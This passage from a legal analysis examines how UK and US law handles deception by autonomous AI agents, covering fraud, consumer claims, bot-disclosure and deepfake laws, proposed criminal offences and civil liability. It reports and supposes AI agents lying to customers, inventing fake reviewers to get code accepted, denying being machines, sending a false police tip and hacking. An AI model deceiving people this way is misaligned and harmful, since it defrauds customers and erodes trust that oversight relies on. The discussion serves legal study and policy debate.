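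The customer still has some protection. UK rules often require a bank to check the payer's identity with a fingerprint, a code or something similar, and a bank that skipped a required check generally has to refund the payment. Credit-card issuers also commonly suspend a disputed charge while they investigate. For bank transfers, a court or ombudsman could treat deception of the assistant as deception of its user, which would suit the purpose of the reimbursement rules better than a literal reading. But if another company's AI agent had invented the invoice unprompted, the bank might also argue that there was no fraudster.

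### Two hundred thousand losses of $12

A company can also profit from a lie that everyone agrees is unlawful. Suppose a streaming service tells its AI support agent to raise revenue. The agent falsely tells 200,000 customers that their plan is about to end and moves them to a more expensive one. Each customer pays an extra $12 before noticing, so the company collects $2.4 million. Its emails prove that a director knew about the lie and let it continue.

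Each customer has a valid claim worth $12. Filing it in a California small-claims court costs $30, which the customer can recover by winning, but few people would give up a morning for $12. If one in a thousand did and won, the company would refund $2,400 and keep $2,397,600. Some states award more, such as Massachusetts, where consumers who win get at least $25 plus their lawyer's fees, but 200 awards of $25 would total only $5,000.

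Many companies' terms also require customers to arbitrate disputes privately and individually. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple sued over $30.22 in sales tax they had paid on phones that AT&T advertised as free. California's courts had refused to enforce clauses that stopped customers from joining together over such small sums, but the Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode this rule. Justice Breyer argued in dissent that hardly anyone would sue alone over $30.

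Lawyers have since turned these clauses against the companies by filing many customers' claims at once. The company usually has to pay most of the fees for each arbitration. If it owed $300 per case, 10,000 claims would cost it $3 million, more than it took from all 200,000 customers. Some companies have responded by rewriting their terms so that arbitrators hear large groups of claims in small batches.

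Without an arbitration clause, a class action would work fairly well here. If the lawyers took 30%, $1.68 million would be left, or $8.40 for each customer before administrative costs. The company's records would identify every victim, which is seldom the case in false advertising.

Regulators are better placed to enforce the law, because an arbitration clause does not bind a government that never signed it. The FTC's power to obtain refunds is limited, but California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation of the state's unfair competition law. For 200,000 violations, the maximum is $500 million. No judge would order that, but even 1% of it, $5 million, would be more than twice what the company took.

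The law is therefore adequate on paper, but somebody has to notice the deception before it can be enforced. Each customer sees one small charge with a plausible explanation, and only the company can see all 200,000. Courts and regulators have good reason not to spend public money on a dispute over $12. That reason doesn't apply when one company has collected $2.4 million from such charges, but the two situations look the same from outside the company.

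### Laws for bots, deepfakes and therapists

Most laws aimed specifically at deception by or with AI apply only to particular settings. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), which took effect in July 2019, prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity". The law applies only if the bot's user also intends to deceive that person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote.

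This leaves out AISI's fake programmers, who were not selling anything or canvassing for votes. If Muse had told a buyer in California "yep I'm here!", there would at least have been a sale, but the seller never meant to hide that he was using an assistant. The law also exempts people who disclose that the bot is a bot. A dealer's agent could introduce itself as an AI and then lie about the mixer without breaking this law, though the general rules on misleading customers would still apply.

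Chatbots have denied being machines in many other settings. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) describes *WIRED*'s tests of Meta's character chatbots. When asked if it was an AI, a chef character named Max replied, "I'm the real deal, baby!" The bill, AB 410, would have required any bot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human to identify itself at the start, answer truthfully when asked, and not mislead people about what it was. Violations would have cost $1,000 each. The bill passed the Assembly by 77 votes to 2 and had Microsoft's support, but a committee held it back on 29 August 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025). California did pass a disclosure law for companion chatbots that year, but it exempts bots used only for customer service. EU law has a broader duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

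Laws on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) are much more common. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) counts 29 American states with election deepfake laws in effect. Most require a disclosure when a political advertisement uses AI. Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a period before an election, and Maryland bans them all year. According to WashU Law's *Political Media*, many state laws apply only for 60 to 120 days before a vote and only to false depictions of candidates. Ballotpedia's *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (2026) counts 48 states with laws on sexual deepfakes.

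These laws mainly protect the person in the picture. According to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, most of the election laws let the candidate sue whoever paid for the advertisement, though in a few states, such as Maryland, only the government can act. Voters who believed the fake usually have no claim. Similarly, Lui and Miglionico explain in *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams* that Britain's Online Safety Act created offences for sharing intimate deepfakes and requires platforms to take proportionate steps against fraudulent content, but does not make platforms directly liable to people who lose money in a scam.

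California's AI Transparency Act requires AI providers to offer users the option of a visible disclosure in images, video and audio, according to CalMatters' *SB 1000* (2026). The requirement doesn't extend to text, so it doesn't cover false statements in emails, which are how most agents deceive people.

Licensing law has long prohibited people from claiming to be doctors or psychologists when they are not. In 2025 California extended this rule to AI through AB 489, which makes the companies that develop or deploy a chatbot responsible if its advertising or conversation implies that it holds a health-care licence. The rule suits autonomous deception quite well because it applies to what the chatbot says, regardless of why it says it. But it protects only professional titles. A chatbot that tells a depressed user "I went through this myself and stopped taking the pills" has not claimed a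 licence, though the statement might do more harm than a false claim to hold one.

| Law | Lies it covers | A similar lie outside it |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | A bot poses as a person to make a sale or sway a vote | A bot poses as several programmers to get code approved |
| Election deepfake laws | A fake video shows a candidate saying something invented | A fake video shows a hospital director announcing that the emergency ward is closed |
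| Sexual deepfake laws | A fake intimate image shows a real person | A fake photograph puts the same person at a meeting that never took place |
| Health licensing laws | A chatbot claims to be a psychologist | A chatbot claims to have recovered from the user's illness |

General law covers some of the lies in the last column. The hospital director might sue for defamation, and a patient harmed by the delay might sue for negligence. Laws written for one setting also have the advantage of making clear what they prohibit. But legislatures choose those settings in response to past scandals, and an agent tells whatever lies its task rewards, which may fall outside them.

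### Fake reviewers and public trust

Most of the world's computers depend on open-source software, which relies on strangers to check one another's work. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years winning the trust of the tool's maintainer, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the maintainer to hand over more control. AISI's agent used much the same method.

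Suppose an agent invents five reviewers to praise a mediocre but harmless new feature, and the maintainer accepts it. The feature contains no malicious code, so the hacking laws do not apply. The maintainer loses a few hours, and users lose nothing they would notice. But the deception damages the review process, because maintainers who hear about it must wonder whether their other contributors are real.

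Nobody is well placed to sue over that. To have standing in an American federal court, plaintiffs must show a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court allowed damages claims over the false flags only for the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses. It found that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete injury from the flags in their files. Programmers who trust their colleagues a little less would have an even weaker claim.

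State courts can have looser standing rules, but since 2004 California has required private plaintiffs under its unfair competition law to show lost money or property. The maintainer might have standing because of the wasted hours, but would still need a legal claim that compensates for them. The platform that hosts the project could rely on its contract. AISI reports that GitHub, which hosted the project AISI's agent targeted, confirmed that some of the agent's actions broke GitHub's terms of service. In practice, a platform removes the accounts and the material, as GitHub and AISI did, rather than suing.

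The law protects institutions such as courts, police forces and federal agencies from lies even if nobody loses money. A 2024 FTC rule also bans fake customer reviews, so a seller that invents five happy buyers of its mixer risks heavy fines. No comparable rule bans inventing five happy reviewers of free software, although far more people may depend on the software than on the mixer.

There are decent reasons to limit who can sue. Standing requirements keep people from suing over public disputes that merely annoy them, and legislatures can let an attorney general act when an injury affects everyone. Open-source projects can protect themselves by verifying contributors' identities or limiting what newcomers may do, but many contributors have good reasons to stay anonymous, and volunteers would have to do the checking.

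### Why courts and lawmakers leave some lies alone

In his separate opinion in *Kousisis*, Justice Gorsuch imagined a babysitter who lies about her criminal record to get a job, takes excellent care of the children and collects her pay. As the Congressional Research Service recounts, he feared that the majority's reading would make her guilty of federal fraud and turn prosecutors and courts into "morality police". The majority replied that a lie must be material to count as fraud, which excludes everyday misstatements, but it did not decide exactly what "material" means.

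An offence of "deception by an AI system" would be much broader than wire fraud. It would cover a poker program that bluffs, an agent that bluffs about its budget in a negotiation, and perhaps a game character that lies to the player as part of the plot. The babysitter example is less reassuring when an agent can tell the same lie to 200,000 families, but that is a reason to punish large schemes rather than every lie.

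The American constitution also limits which lies legislatures can punish. In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a member of a Californian water board, told a public meeting that he was a retired marine who had received the Medal of Honor. He had never served. A federal law made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals, but in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck it down by six votes to three. The lead opinion held that false statements do not lose constitutional protection just because they are false, and warned against letting the government list subjects on which lying is a crime. It accepted that the government may punish perjury, lies to officials, and lies told to obtain money or other valuable benefits, such as a job. The next year Congress passed a narrower law covering people who falsely claim certain medals to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

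The money-or-property limit in fraud law is therefore partly a policy choice that Congress could change. A law against lying to obtain a "tangible benefit" could cover some of the logins and approvals that the wire fraud statute does not. Courts have not settled how far such a law could go. Several states made it a crime to lie to gain entry to a farm after animal-welfare activists had done so. One federal appeals court struck down Idaho's ban on entering farms by misrepresentation in 2018, but another upheld a similar Iowa provision in 2021.

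Federal judges have struck down election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, and the satirical site The Babylon Bee challenged a Californian law against materially deceptive election content, and Mendez (2025) struck it down in *Kohls v. Bonta*. He found that the law "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker" (Daily Journal, *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional*, 2025). He accepted that protecting elections is a compelling aim, but thought that California could have pursued it while restricting less speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025). California has appealed. In January 2026 another federal judge struck down Hawaii's law, partly because the state had not shown that teaching voters to recognise fakes would work less well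 than the law (The Washington Times, 2026).

Those rulings protect people who joke about politicians. They protect a dealer whose software makes false claims about mixers much less, because false commercial advertising has little constitutional protection. The difficult cases fall between these two, such as a rule that every bot must identify itself. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to AB 410, arguing that requiring disclosure from all bots, including harmless ones, serves no significant interest and violates the First Amendment. It pointed out that people write the code, and that some chatbots only deliver answers a person wrote in advance.

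*AB 410*, by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, replies that modern chatbots are different because their programmers do not choose the words. It cites Justice Barrett's suggestion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that technology may "attenuate the connection" between an AI system's output and anyone's right to free speech. It also quotes the law professor Cass Sunstein, who sees no more reason to give free speech rights to ChatGPT than to a toaster, but adds that restricting AI speech might still violate people's rights. The committee accepts that a bot could qualify for protection if someone has carefully tuned it to express their own views.

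The committee considers the constitutional objection weakest for autonomous deception. If an operator defends itself against criminal charges by saying that nobody at the company chose the agent's words, it cannot easily argue in a constitutional challenge that those words were the company's own expression.

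## The case for new criminal offences

English law already punishes people for harm done by something that cannot itself be guilty. Under the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, the owner of a dog that is dangerously out of control commits an offence, and if the dog kills someone, the owner can go to prison for up to 14 years. The prosecution doesn't have to prove what the dog intended. People who want new offences for AI would take the same approach. The crime would be what a person did or failed to do with an AI agent, and the agent's lie would count only as the result.

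To illustrate why new offences might be necessary, Paul Ohm told the Senate that reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). An offence based on OpenAI's own conduct would not depend on treating the agent as an employee.

Congress is already considering one such crime in the GUARD Act, a bill about children and chatbots. It would punish companies that knowingly give minors access to AI companions that solicit or produce sexual content, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal and Murphy Cosponsor Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children From AI Chatbots*. The crime is offering the product, so a court would not need to decide what the chatbot intended. A committee approved the bill unanimously, according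 to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley. By contrast, the AI Fraud Accountability Act, described in WGMD's *Senators Blunt Rochester and Sheehy Introduce AI Fraud Accountability Act*, would punish using AI to impersonate someone for money. This bill is aimed at human scammers and would probably add little when an agent invents a false identity on its own.

### Three ways to write the offence

One option is to make it a crime to recklessly run a dangerous agent. The prosecutor would have to prove that the operator knew of a serious risk that the agent would deceive people and took that risk without good reason. In the mixer case, a manager who had seen two invented inspection results and left the agent running would be guilty, even without knowing about the message to the bakery. The weakness is that recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so an operator who never reads its agent's messages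 would be harder to convict than one who does.

A legislature could instead punish the failure to take reasonable precautions. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 does this for physical danger. An employer commits an offence by exposing the public to risks it could reasonably have avoided, even if nobody gets hurt, and the employer must prove that it did what was reasonably practicable. A similar law for AI agents could require a dealer to test its sales agent and read a sample of its messages. A dealer that failed to do so could be convicted even if it did not know the agent was lying. However, nobody has yet settled which precautions against a lying agent are reasonable.

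The last design makes a company guilty of failing to prevent an offence by someone acting for it. The prosecutor proves the underlying offence, and the company must then show that it had reasonable procedures to prevent it. This works well when a salesman is dishonest, but with software there may be no underlying offence to prove.

| Design | What the prosecutor must prove | When the mixer dealer is guilty | Main weakness |
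|---|---|---|---|
| Recklessly running a dangerous agent | Awareness of an unjustified risk | The manager had seen earlier lies | Rewards operators who don't look |
| Failing to take reasonable precautions | Exposure to an avoidable risk | Nobody tested the agent or checked its messages | No settled standard of care |
| Failing to prevent an offence | An offence by someone acting for the company | A person at the dealer committed fraud and the dealer had no reasonable procedures | Software cannot commit the offence |

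Krook would make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. People who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards would commit an offence based on intent. This offence is the easiest to justify, because the offender deliberately removed a protection. Strict liability for users is much harder to justify. It is common knowledge that AI systems sometimes make false statements, so a sales manager who asks an agent to raise revenue could be liable for its false statements after doing what any sales manager would do.

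### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill that combines the first two designs. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law.

The CFAA already has a provision on reckless damage. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, rely on it in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) to argue that a company might be liable if it switches off a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to the internet. But the provision applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result, so the break-in itself must still be intentional.

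They also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers. Morris did not intend the damage, but he did intend his program to enter other people's machines. OpenAI, by contrast, ran its models in a test environment meant to contain them. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider charging such attacks under the CFAA as it stands.

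The bill would make the charge easier. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese summary of the international coverage, gives its main provisions:

- Operators would be criminally and civilly liable if they know that their agent will "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking.
- Developers would be liable in the same ways if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it.
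- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against both, including for conspiracy and attempt.

The state of mind required of operators is not entirely clear. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), which describes Hawley's plans just before the announcement, refers to "reckless deployment" by users and "reckless design" by AI firms. An operator can deploy an agent recklessly without knowing that it will hack anyone. If the prosecution must prove such knowledge, the bill would not cover most first incidents.

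The "should have known" test for developers is a negligence standard, which is unusually low for a serious crime. The knowledge requirement would hardly matter for the leading companies, because they already know about their models' hacking abilities from testing before release. Their liability would depend almost entirely on whether a jury thought their safeguards were reasonable.

In the headline of a release carried by Targeted News Service, Murphy's office promised that developers would have to "Prioritize Safety or Face Prison Time". Neither that headline nor 葉's summary gives a maximum sentence. Under the current CFAA, a first offence carries up to five years in prison for recklessly causing serious damage after an intentional break-in, and up to ten for causing such damage intentionally. A company can only be fined, so no one can be imprisoned unless an individual is found responsible.

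The bill deals with hacking, which most lies don't involve. When Claude sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police, it used a form that anyone could fill in. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant did not break the CFAA by searching a database he was allowed to use, even though he did it for a bribe. By the same reasoning, submitting a lie through a public form is not unauthorised access. The mixer agent sent an email, so it didn't enter anyone's computer either.

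The bill would cover an agent's lie if it led to unauthorised access to a computer. If an agent posed as a technician, obtained an employee's password and used it to log in, prosecutors could charge the operator or developer over the login. AISI's agent came close to this when it tried to persuade people to run harmful code. But the bill would not cover an agent's lie to win approval for harmless code or to keep a customer's money.

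The bill has not become law. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the senators had introduced it, while LaCasse refers to plans to introduce it. In his release, also carried by Targeted News Service, Hawley says only that they "announced" it. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the senators would have to start again. Hawley is at odds with much of his party. Roll Call reports that at his September hearing on rogue agents, the Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China.

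Cohen and colleagues note that an executive order of June 2026 tells the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI for hacking. That helps when a human uses an agent to break in, but an executive order cannot remove the intent requirement from a statute.

### The British offence of failing to prevent fraud

A United Kingdom offence comes closer to the mixer case. Since 1 September 2025, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 has made a large organisation guilty of an offence if an "associated person" commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. The prosecution does not have to show that any director or manager knew about the fraud. The penalty is an unlimited fine.

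An organisation is large if it meets two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. An associated person is an employee, an agent, a subsidiary or anyone else who performs services for the organisation or on its behalf. The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or if it was reasonable to have none. Under government guidance, such procedures include risk assessment, training and monitoring.

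Suppose a salesman at a large equipment company falsely tells a bakery that a mixer passed inspection. He commits fraud, and the company is also guilty of an offence unless it can show that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. If an AI agent sends the same message instead, the company probably commits no offence.

The AI agent performs services on the company's behalf, but it is not a person. In British statutes, "person" normally includes companies and other bodies of people, and nothing suggests that it includes software. The "agent" in the definition is a legal agent, which is also a person. Even if Parliament added software to the list, the prosecution would still have to prove that the AI agent committed fraud, which requires dishonesty. The developer is a person and might count as associated with the company, but it did not commit fraud, because it knew nothing about the mixer.

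The offence is more useful once someone at the company discovers the deception. If a junior manager learns that the agent is deceiving customers and dishonestly leaves it running to keep sales up, the manager may well be committing fraud. The company could then be guilty even though no director knew about it.

### What the Law Commission has said

The Law Commission helped bring about this offence by suggesting it as an option in a 2022 paper on corporate crime. In its 2025 discussion paper on AI, the Commission explains how requiring a mental element can leave nobody liable, but it does not propose a new offence to fill that gap.

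In 2022, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission made detailed proposals for one kind of autonomous system, the self-driving car. They recommended that the person in the driving seat should not be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. The company behind the car would answer to a regulator, which could fine it or withdraw its authorisation. They also recommended new criminal offences for companies that mislead the regulator about safety or withhold information from it. Parliament adopted most of this scheme in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

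Under the same approach, a developer that hid test results showing that its sales agent lied would commit a crime, but a dealer whose agent lied to a bakery would not. Criminal liability would fall on people who concealed what they knew, where it is easiest to defend. But this approach depends on a regulator that approves the product and demands the information, and sales agents have no such regulator.

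### How small an amendment could be

Parliament could cover many AI agents without deciding whether software can be dishonest. The following addition to the failure-to-prevent offence is only an illustration, and no legislature has proposed it:

> This section also applies where a relevant body uses an automated system that makes a false or misleading representation likely to benefit the body, and the system holds information showing that the representation is false or misleading.

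Under the amendment, a prosecutor would have to prove two facts instead of the fraudster's state of mind, and could often do so from records. For the mixer agent, those facts are that it held the inspection report and that its message was likely to win a sale. If the agent had been unable to open the report and had written "passed" because it usually wrote that, the company would not be guilty. The defence of reasonable procedures would still apply in every case.

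The amendment would still cover some honest errors. An agent might have the right report but misread it in a way that happens to favour the seller. A company with good procedures could rely on the defence, but it would have to prove that it had them. The amendment also leaves out small businesses, probably including the bakery's dealer, unless Parliament lowers the size limit.

It would not cover a false police tip either, since the tip did not benefit Anthropic. Pennsylvania would need a separate offence, such as recklessly allowing an automated system to send the police false information. A prosecutor would still have to show that someone had recognised that particular risk, and it can be hard to prove what a developer foresaw.

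### Objections to new offences

Many lawyers would object that these offences punish people who have done nothing wrong. Requiring proof of recklessness largely avoids this problem, because a person who knowingly takes an unjustified risk with other people's money is at fault. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that after several hacking incidents AI companies can no longer say they didn't know their agents could do this. The incidents are evidence that the companies knew of a risk, but they don't prove that the companies knew a particular agent would break in. The objection is much stronger against the "should have known" test for developers. A legislature could meet it by reserving prison for people who were at least reckless and punishing carelessness only with a fine on the company.

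New offences might also discourage people from using agents that do more good than harm. Agents in the simulated businesses made false claims so often that few companies would let an agent write to customers if each false claim could lead to a criminal case. A defence for companies that took reasonable precautions should prevent this, provided they know in advance what is expected of them. Official guidance would help, as it does for the British offence.

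The design of the offence also affects how much companies try to find out about risks. Cohen and colleagues advise companies that reduce safeguards during tests to record the risks, the containment measures and the people who approved the decision, because the record may defeat an accusation of recklessness. But the same record would also show that the company knew about the danger. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend asking fewer questions, which would benefit the company if the law punished only recklessness, but not if it imposed a duty to take precautions.

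New offences would give prosecutors a lot of discretion. A busy AI sales agent can send thousands of messages a week, so a determined prosecutor could probably find a false one at almost any company. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, every state attorney general could bring cases too, and some might choose companies they dislike for other reasons. Security researchers have long complained that the CFAA is too broad, and the Justice Department eventually adopted a policy against charging those who act in good faith. Legislatures can limit prosecutors' discretion by requiring serious harm or a senior official's consent. The UK's Bribery Act, for example, requires the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions or the head of the Serious Fraud Office.

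None of these offences would do much about operators whom nobody can identify. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and remove its safeguards. If that person's agent cheats someone and police can trace it only to an anonymous account, they have nobody to charge. The same is true of human fraudsters who hide well, so it is a poor reason to excuse the operators whom police can find. It is harder to decide whether the model's developer should be liable instead. If "reasonable safeguards" in the Hawley–Murphy bill means safeguards that a stranger cannot remove, the bill could amount to a ban on releasing capable open-weight models. Otherwise, developers could comply with safeguards that users remove within days. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, according to 葉.

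Bailey told Johnson that it was unclear whether amending the CFAA would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. But a law can mention machines without naming a product, as the Fraud Act 2006 does in covering lies told to automated systems.

The most persuasive objection to new criminal offences is that civil penalties can achieve the same result with less risk of injustice. A $5 million penalty affects a company in much the same way whether a criminal or a civil court imposes it, and the civil case is easier to prove. California has already stopped defendants in civil cases from blaming the AI. Ohm, who sees a place for criminal law, also told the Senate that the common law is flexible enough to deal with many of these harms, according to Roll Call.

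Criminal law still has some advantages. Executives can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders or insurers, and police can search a company's offices for evidence that victims with little money could not afford to look for. Criminal courts can impose more than fines. Nair (2026), in *Florida AG Proposes Criminal Liability for AI Chatbots That Aid Crimes*, reports that a proposal by Florida's attorney general would let courts appoint a monitor for a convicted company or suspend its business. But regulators and civil courts can sometimes impose similar restrictions. A new crime is easiest to justify for individuals who knew that an agent was deceiving people and let it continue, particularly where existing offences require knowledge of the exact false statement. Civil penalties will usually be enough for companies that were merely careless.

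### Punishing the AI system

A few scholars have suggested prosecuting the AI system itself. The law professor Gabriel Hallevy argued in 2010 that an AI system could satisfy the legal elements of a crime, and compared deleting one to the death penalty. Supporters point out that the law already punishes companies, which have no minds of their own. By convicting a system, a court would also publicly recognise that the victim was wronged, even if no human was to blame.

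Punishing a company takes money from its owners, which gives them a reason to change how it behaves. But an AI system has no money to lose, and its developer can delete or retrain it without a trial. If a system did change its behaviour to avoid punishment, it might learn to hide its lies better. Krook finds the idea of punishing AI systems unsatisfying on practical grounds. There is also a danger that companies would welcome the conviction of a chatbot, because they could shift the blame onto it.

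## The case for civil liability without proof of intent

The bakery can probably get its $40,000 back without proving that anyone lied. Under American sales law, a seller's factual statement about the goods is a promise, called an express warranty, if it is part of the bargain. The dealer's agent wrote that the mixer had passed inspection, so the dealer broke a promise regardless of what its staff knew. The bakery can also claim profits it lost while the mixer was out of order, if the dealer had reason to expect them. English law helps the buyer almost as much. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a seller whose false statement led to a contract pays damages as if for fraud, unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement and did believe it. The dealer could hardly prove that, because its own inspector had failed the machine.

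Both claims succeed only if the agent's message counts as the dealer's. An American court would probably accept that it does, since nearly every state has a statute that allows software to make a binding contract for a business even if no employee reviewed it.

Contract law mostly protects the buyer, however, so civil liability without proof of intent matters most to people who relied on an agent's false statement but bought nothing. Suppose the baker borrowed the $40,000 from her aunt. Before lending it, the aunt wrote to the dealer, and the agent told her, as it had told the baker, that the mixer had passed. The mixer fails, the bakery closes and the aunt is never repaid. She has to sue in tort because she bought nothing from the dealer, and she can't prove deceit because nobody at the dealer knew about the agent's message.

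### What the aunt can claim now

Her best claim is negligent misrepresentation. In the usual American version, a business that carelessly gives false information to guide someone else's transaction is liable for the money that person loses by relying on it. Courts limit this duty of care to people the business meant to inform or knew it was informing. The aunt clearly qualifies, because she asked a question and got a direct answer. But some states add conditions. New York requires a special relationship, closer than the one between an ordinary buyer and seller, and Illinois generally allows the claim only against businesses that supply information for a living. A mixer dealer could escape liability in either state. Elsewhere the aunt would still have to prove carelessness, which was easier in *Moffatt* because Air Canada offered no evidence about its chatbot.

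The developer never told the aunt anything, so she would need an ordinary negligence claim against it. That claim would face the bar on recovering pure economic loss. When a gas well near Los Angeles leaked for months in 2015 and 2016, thousands of residents moved away and local shops lost customers. California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that the shops could not sue the gas company in negligence, because they had lost only money. Courts fear that a single mistake can cause financial losses throughout an economy, with no obvious point at which to cut off liability. That concern justifies limiting claims like the shops', but it is a poor reason to reject the aunt's, since the agent knew whom it was writing to and she cannot lose more than she lent. Courts allow negligent misrepresentation claims partly because liability is limited in this way. They have rarely had to decide whether the same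 exception should cover a company that built the software but gave no information itself.

Under product liability, the aunt would not have to prove carelessness if the agent was defective, but she would face the same difficulty with lost money. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopaedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* recounts a more recent case, *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which the court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer proceed. That judge distinguished defects in the app's design from the ideas it expressed. A developer would say that "the mixer passed" is an expressed idea, like the advice in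 the mushroom book. The aunt would reply that the agent gives false answers when the truth would lose a sale, which is a fault in how the developer made it. She has the better argument, but she would need evidence of more than one false answer.

Vicarious liability does not help her, because software has no legal duties to breach and so cannot commit the tort for which an employer would pay. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* treats this as a reason to impose duties on AI agents directly, so that an agent's breach could count as the wrong for which its principal pays. The proposal is coherent, but a legislature willing to do that could more simply make the dealer liable for what its agent writes.

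### Objective standards for agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from the worry that intent requirements could immunise people who use AI. They compare an AI program to an agent that acts for someone and creates risks but has no intentions. They argue that courts should apply objective standards both to what such an agent does and to the people and companies behind it.

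A court applying an objective standard can ascribe an intention by presuming that actors intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, given what they know. Or it can ignore intention and ask whether the conduct met a standard such as reasonable care or strict liability. Ayres and Balkin would accept either approach, depending on the area of law.

Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. An American public figure who sues for libel must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. No one can show this of a language model. Ayres and Balkin argue that the rule exists to protect human liberty and keep people from being afraid to discuss public affairs, reasons that don't apply to a program, which has no liberty and feels no fear. They would treat a chatbot that invents a scandal like a defectively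 designed product, to give everyone in the chain of production a reason to reduce the risk, for instance by installing filters.

Fear of liability can still lead companies to restrict what their programs say. A developer that must pay damages for every false statement its chatbot makes about a politician may train it to refuse questions about politicians, which would be a loss to the people asking. This objection is much weaker when a sales agent is describing mixers, because nobody loses any freedom if the agent declines to vouch for a machine whose inspection record it cannot open.

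The first kind of objective standard can be applied to the five elements of deceit as follows, although Ayres and Balkin do not analyze deceit in their summary.

| Element of deceit | Present law | With an ascribed intention | The message about the mixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | The defendant made one | Unchanged | "Passed" was false |
| Scienter | The defendant knew it was false or was reckless | A reasonable person with the same information would have known | The inspection record showed a failure |
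| Intent that the victim rely on it | The defendant wanted this | Reliance was a foreseeable result | The agent was answering a direct question |
| Justified reliance | The victim had good reason to believe it | Unchanged | The dealer had access to the records |
| Loss | The victim lost money by relying on it | Unchanged | $40,000 |

The second row leaves a difficult choice open, because "the same information" could mean what the manager knew or what the agent had been given. The manager had never heard of the failed inspection, so the dealer is again not liable under the first reading, but is liable under the second. The second reading is closer to how courts treat a human employee's knowledge, and it is fairer, since the dealer chose to give the agent its records and let it answer on the company's behalf.

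Judging the agent's statement by the information it had would also spare victims from having to prove intent, the hardest question of proof. If the agent could not open the record and wrote "passed" out of habit, a reasonable person with the same information would not have written "passed", so the aunt would win whether the agent had lied or hallucinated. No expert would have to reconstruct its aims. However, "deceit" would then cover honest mistakes. Courts sometimes award punitive damages for fraud, on top of compensation, and they should not do so on a presumption alone.

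The dealer would pay under this rule because the agent spoke for it. Whether the developer also pays depends on the other objective standard, reasonable care in designing and testing the agent. A plaintiff can find it hard to prove that a developer fell short of that standard. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court ruled against him in 2025, partly because he had not shown what a more careful company would have done differently.

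Ayres and Balkin propose a safe harbour for copyright, under which an AI company that takes a series of reasonable steps to reduce infringement has a defence even if some infringement still occurs. A similar defence for false statements would make it clear what companies have to do, but people harmed by a false statement could not recover their losses from a company that had taken those steps.

### Who pays for the harm that care does not prevent

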